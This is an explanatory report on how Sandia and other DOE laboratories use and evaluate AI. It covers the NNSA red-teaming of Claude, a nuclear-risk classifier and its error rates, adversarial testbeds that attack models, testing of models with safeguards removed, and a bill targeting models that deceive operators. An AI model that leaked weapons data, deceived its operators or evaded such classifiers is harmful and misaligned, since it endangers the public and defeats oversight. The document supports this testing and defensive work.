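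The same arithmetic helps scientists compare theories and choose experiments. A test that gave a warning for half of the faulty batches and half of the sound ones wouldn't be worth running, because the engineer's estimate would stay at 10% whatever the result. Real problems are harder because they may involve hundreds of unknown quantities, and calculating how likely a result is under each theory may take a long simulation. The scientist also has to choose sensible starting probabilities.

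Tommie Catanach, the Sandia researcher who leads Agent Bayes, says that this work now takes both a subject expert and a statistician. Probabilistic programming software already automates some of it. The user describes a statistical model in code, and the software does the updating. *Inside the Genesis Mission’s first cohort* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) quotes Catanach as saying that these tools "still require a lot of expertise to use". Agent Bayes is supposed to work at a higher level than these tools, helping scientists who aren't statisticians reason through decisions.

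To qualify for one of the larger Phase II awards, the team must show that its system has an advantage over what is already available. Catanach interprets this as doing better than "a naive AI implementation" or a probabilistic programming language on its default settings. She expects that to be difficult in nine months, since she is used to three-year projects.

This is a better test than anything NNSA has published for Aires Tide because it specifies the alternatives in advance, but those alternatives are fairly weak. A scientist deciding whether to use Agent Bayes would also want to know how it compares with a good statistician and how often it is confidently wrong. The naive version is likely to improve during the project as AI companies release better models. The teams were just starting in September 2026, so results are unlikely before the middle of 2027.

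### Objections to speeding up weapons work

Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory on behalf of nearby residents, argues that AI could accelerate nuclear weapons work while public oversight stays as slow as it is now. It warns that an AI summary of a safety document might miss a hazard or sound too certain, and workers might then get the wrong protective equipment. Faster experiments could also mean more hazardous material and waste than a site can handle safely. Outsiders would find the work harder to review if it depended on classified data and companies' software. The group was writing about Livermore, but most of its argument applies to Sandia as well.

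NNSA answers that people remain in charge. Its Aires Tide announcement quotes Williams promising to keep "human judgment firmly at the center". In his essay, Williams separates designing weapons, where he thinks AI can do good, from deciding to use them, which is for the president alone. He adds that AI may assist the people who make decisions but can't take over their responsibility or replace their expertise.

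The distinction is sound, but it mostly addresses worries about launch decisions, while Tri-Valley CAREs is asking about safety reviews and engineering. The group wants clear standards for when the laboratories may use AI, independent checks of the results, records of uncertainty, and accountability when an AI's recommendation is wrong. Williams's essay and NNSA's announcement offer a principle without those details. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* makes a similar complaint about launch decisions, that governments agree on keeping a "human in the loop" but not on what the phrase means.

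An engineer who uses the Aires Tide method to choose among five designs from an AI judges only those five. If the AI set up a simulation incorrectly, all five could share the same flaw. Physical tests will often catch such mistakes in a flight body. They are less reassuring for a part that has to work after decades in storage, or in a nuclear environment that engineers can only partly reproduce.

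Others object to the weapons themselves. In a foreword to Stimson Center's *Gambling on Armageddon*, former congressman John Tierney warns of a new global nuclear arms race, though he doesn't mention AI. Williams says the United States is in a "capabilities race", not an arms race. He argues that if America can quickly field tailored weapons, its rivals will have less reason to seek an advantage from new ones. But they might copy the approach instead. Williams himself justifies NNSA's faster schedule by pointing to Russian and Chinese weapons programs, and it's hard to see why Russia and China wouldn't respond the same way to American ones.

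### What a fair measurement would need

Sandia could measure AI's contribution by giving two similar teams the same flight vehicle requirements, simulation software, computers and printer, but giving only one team the AI agents. It would time each team from when it received the requirements until its vehicle passed an agreed flight test, and would also count engineers' hours and computing costs. Specialists would judge the designs without knowing which team had made them.

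Comparing one pair of teams wouldn't prove much, because one might have better engineers. A cheaper approach would be to split a single project into many small design jobs, such as brackets and payload mounts, and assign them at random to engineers with or without AI. Sandia would also have to track faults that turned up later, because repairs could take more time than AI had saved. To separate out the effect of printing, it could get a price and delivery date for a forged body of the same design.

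Turner says the next step is to optimize the design now that the team has data from the May flights. Sandia could run the comparison as part of that work, and could publish its existing cost and time data sooner.

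## The claim that the laboratories should evaluate AI

A chatbot's answer to a question about how to build a nuclear weapon is dangerous only if it is right, and most people who could tell have security clearances. The company that made the chatbot usually can't check the answer, because much of the relevant physics and engineering is classified. A government expert who told the company exactly which parts were right would be revealing classified information.

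DOE's laboratories have the experts, the classified data and computers authorized to hold it. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* calls its machines a "neutral platform" for testing AI. According to the department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), NNSA's red teams look for ways a model could help a terrorist group or another country start or advance a nuclear weapons program.

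The argument is stronger for nuclear weapons than for other subjects. Universities and companies can test whether a model writes good code or gives useful advice on biology, and the National Security Agency (NSA) knows at least as much about hacking as DOE does.

### Two kinds of testbed

DOE uses the word "testbed" both for computers and for systems that test AI models. It counts dedicated AI testbeds at seven laboratories, but the testbeds it describes are mostly hardware, as are Sandia's best-known examples.

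Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion artificial neurons. Sandia also has a server board with 48 SpiNNaker2 chips, another design that imitates the brain. Researchers hope such chips will run some kinds of AI on much less energy.

Kingfisher uses Cerebras chips. Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into many small processors, but Cerebras leaves it whole, making a chip the size of a dinner plate with 900,000 processors and memory close to them. In *Sandia deploys cutting-edge Cerebras CS-3 testbed for AI workloads*, Sandia National Laboratories reports that it installed the first four of a planned eight systems in October 2024. It wanted to measure how accurately and at what scale the systems could train models, how quickly staff could develop those models, and how much power the training used.

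These measures can conflict. Suppose one machine trains a model in 10 hours at 20 kilowatts, and another takes 16 hours at 10 kilowatts. The first is faster but uses 200 kilowatt-hours, compared with 160 for the second. Either would be a poor purchase if engineers needed a year to rewrite their software for it.

Spectra is a 64-node Sandia testbed whose chips adapt to the program they are running. Converge Digest reports early support for HPCG, a standard speed test, and for LAMMPS and SPARTA, which simulate atoms and thin gases. Moving such programs to a new kind of chip can take years, so running them without major changes is useful, but it doesn't show that Spectra runs them faster or on less energy.

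Sandia's announcement of Kingfisher gave no measurements either. Justin Newcomer, a senior manager at Sandia, nevertheless said that it would let the laboratories develop large models "without many of the memory and power challenges that GPU systems face". Kingfisher had been installed about a month earlier, and power use was one of the things Sandia planned to test. Sandia later published timings for Chandler, but they came from AMD and Nvidia chips.

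Sandia is also a development partner of Cerebras, whose machine it is testing. Sandia's *The Advanced Memory Technology program kicks off round three with Cerebras* reports that the three NNSA laboratories have begun a third round of joint research with the company. This conflict of interest is fairly mild, because NNSA would bear the consequences if it bought a bad computer.

A hardware test can't show whether an AI model is safe, because a good chip runs a dangerous model just as well as a harmless one. The public examples of DOE testbeds for models come from Livermore, which developed them with DOE's energy cybersecurity office.

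Livermore's Mjölnir testbed tests AI that helps run or plan the power grid. A utility uploads its model, and the testbed attacks it to measure how easily an adversary could make it behave wrongly or leak private data. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users can compare several models to see which is most robust, and by how much.

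Stormbreaker, released in July 2026, extends this to language models and AI agents. An ordinary benchmark gives different models the same fixed questions, but an agent's performance also depends on its instructions, its tools and the system it is working in. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods for dealing with this:

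- "Configuration transfer" changes part of the setup and measures the effect. A tester could give an agent the same grid fault with and without access to live sensor readings.
- "Limit discovery" makes a task harder until the agent fails. The tester might start with one broken power line and keep adding more.

Both methods would suit Sandia's work, since an engineer needs to know when an AI tool stops being reliable. But neither announcement includes any scores or mentions Sandia.

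### DOE's official role

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed DOE to develop tools for testing whether models could create nuclear, biological, chemical or energy security threats. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

DOE's testing had other support by then. In October 2024, Biden had asked DOE and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. A month later, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. DOE's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists Sandia among ten DOE laboratories in the group. The institute chaired the taskforce, whose members were to develop tests and carry out red teaming together.

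TRAINS survived the change of president. The Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. (NIST is the standards agency that houses CAISI.)

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that companies often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model is capable of as well as what it normally refuses to do. The agreements allow classified testing, and experts from other agencies may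 take part. NIST names no DOE laboratory, and Sandia's membership of TRAINS isn't evidence that it tested any of these models.

DOE's part may also be small because of the subjects being tested. TRAINS originally included nuclear security among its subjects, but *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the tests announced in May would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

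DOE has even less of a visible role in the voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June 2026, which gives the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security design the framework in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and Commerce. DOE isn't on the list, which makes sense for a framework about hacking. The administration finished designing the tests by August 3, but a White House official gave no details of how the government would score models or report the results (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

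Two bills in Congress would give DOE a much larger role. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the broader one, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in September 2025. Anyone developing a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part in a DOE testing program before releasing it. DOE could demand the model's code, training data and weights, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, with no action since its introduction (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*).

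Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced a narrower bill, the ATOMIC Act, on July 27, 2026. It would have the national laboratories test the largest developers' models for nuclear risks, including leaks of secret weapons data and attempts to deceive operators. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the bill covers companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, and DOE would have to report to Congress within a year. AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) records only the bill's introduction. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

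The $2 billion threshold leaves out smaller companies. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News (2026) that testing the biggest companies would effectively cover smaller ones, since many of them train on the big companies' models. This is plausible for a model's knowledge but much less so for its safeguards, because a small developer could copy a large model's abilities without its refusals.

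### What the testing has produced

The best-documented example is NNSA's work with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic didn't disclose what the testers found.

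The work led to a tool whose results are public. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff. The signs distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts because Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations and NNSA couldn't share its secrets. Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA's examples. It reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

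These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. The classifier's only mistakes were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is 0.73. In real traffic, by contrast, almost all conversations are harmless.

Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations are worrying and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would catch about 95 of the worrying ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. A test with about a hundred harmless prompts would probably miss an error that rare.

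Anthropic did find false alarms when it tried the classifier on some of its real traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A further review of several flagged conversations together showed that they were harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the original test because the staff hadn't written the prompts to test the classifier.

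NNSA's expertise has helped to produce a working safeguard. Sandia's contribution is unknown, because Anthropic thanks NNSA and "DOE national laboratories" without naming the laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore are more obvious places than Sandia to look for experts on building a nuclear explosive, because they design them.

Sandia was a named participant in the AI Jam Session of February 2025, when more than a thousand scientists across the DOE laboratories spent a day trying out commercial models. In New Mexico, nearly 50 people from Sandia joined about 200 from Los Alamos. They tried problems from their own work on models including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

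The laboratories presented this as a way to gather data on the models' performance. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025) describes no common set of questions, independent grading or comparison group working without AI. The results it reports are participants' impressions. Ben Newton, a Sandia data scientist who doesn't use language models much, said their performance was amazing "in many respects". He may have been right, but someone new to a tool is more likely to notice that it can write a plausible program than to spot a subtle error in it.

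A one-day session like that is a good way for scientists to learn what a model can do, and it could turn up problems to use later in a proper test. DOE's own strategy lists the sessions under workforce training and says they speed up the adoption of AI, which seems more accurate than describing them as evaluation.

### Sandia's published rating of ChatGPT

A paper by seven Sandia researchers and two from Los Alamos is a closer example of model evaluation. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle et al., 2025) proposes a scale for how much a user knows about whether to trust an AI system. An expert rates the system for a particular task, from 1 to 4 in each of five areas. To reach a level, the system must meet all of that level's requirements.

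They rated ChatGPT, running GPT-4, for answering nuclear science questions on behalf of an analyst who checks compliance with nonproliferation agreements. They also rated a set of PhaseNet models, which pick out earthquake waves in sensor data, for detecting events in Italy.

| Area | ChatGPT, nuclear questions | PhaseNet, Italian earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of its performance | 2 | 3 |
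| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

The performance score measures how well someone has tested the system, not how good it is. A model that experts had carefully shown to be wrong half the time could score higher than an excellent model nobody had tested. PhaseNet got a 3 because researchers had measured the share of waves it finds, about 80%, give or take five percentage points. ChatGPT got a 2 because its known results came from general benchmarks.

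Steinmetz and colleagues scored ChatGPT from public information and didn't ask it a new set of nuclear questions. They could find only one public set, which had 100 questions. A weapons laboratory could fill this gap, at least on its classified networks. Tests of a newer model would face the same shortage of questions, however capable the model was. The scale is useful as a checklist, but the researchers acknowledge that its criteria are partly subjective, and they don't report whether different experts would give the same scores.

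DOE's strategy cites the scale as one of NNSA's achievements in trustworthy AI. The scale and Sandia's place in TRAINS are the laboratory's clearest public contributions to evaluating models. DOE, NIST and Anthropic do not credit Sandia by name with any red-teaming results on a commercial model. Sandia may well have produced some, since such work would often be secret.

### Whether the laboratories can be neutral

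One objection is that the laboratories are too close to the AI companies to judge them. They use the companies' models in their own work, and the Genesis Mission relies on the companies' pledges. CSIS reports that Sandia is also developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control. A laboratory that has built its tools around a model may be reluctant to find it unsafe.

 

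As a customer, Sandia has good reason to check whether an AI tool is reliable, because wrong answers would harm its engineers' work. The incentive is weaker for dangers to other people, such as a model helping a stranger make a weapon, because Sandia can keep using the model safely on its own network either way.

Secrecy makes the problem worse because, if NNSA reports that a model is safe, outsiders can't check whether it asked hard enough questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this criticism of the June framework, in which the NSA director helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with "no outside validation". The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that developers have little ability to challenge the decision.

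The federation proposes using federally funded research centers as outside assessors because they don't depend on AI developers for money. It names centers that work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Sandia is the same legal type of center, so the proposal could support using it too. But the companies' contributions to Genesis make Sandia a less convincing choice than a center without such ties.

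Defenders of the laboratories can reply that no one else can do the nuclear part of the evaluation. An independent group without clearances could establish that a model produces text about bomb design, but not whether the methods described would work. DOE also doesn't run the government's testing program. CAISI chairs TRAINS and deals with the companies, so a laboratory's opinion is one of several.

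The point about expertise is convincing. CAISI's role as chair is less reassuring, because CAISI is also the industry's main contact in government, and companies that take part voluntarily could stop sharing their models if CAISI were too harsh. Its role as chair also doesn't help outsiders check a classified result.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill suggests classified assessments by independent third parties, and blind evaluations where feasible, as a partial remedy. One NNSA laboratory could write the questions and another could grade the answers without knowing which company's model had produced them. Cleared reviewers from outside DOE could then check a sample. NNSA could publish the number of questions, how often the graders disagreed and whether newer models were more dangerous than older ones. It would have good reason to leave out the models' names, since a would-be bomb maker could use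 a public ranking to choose a model.
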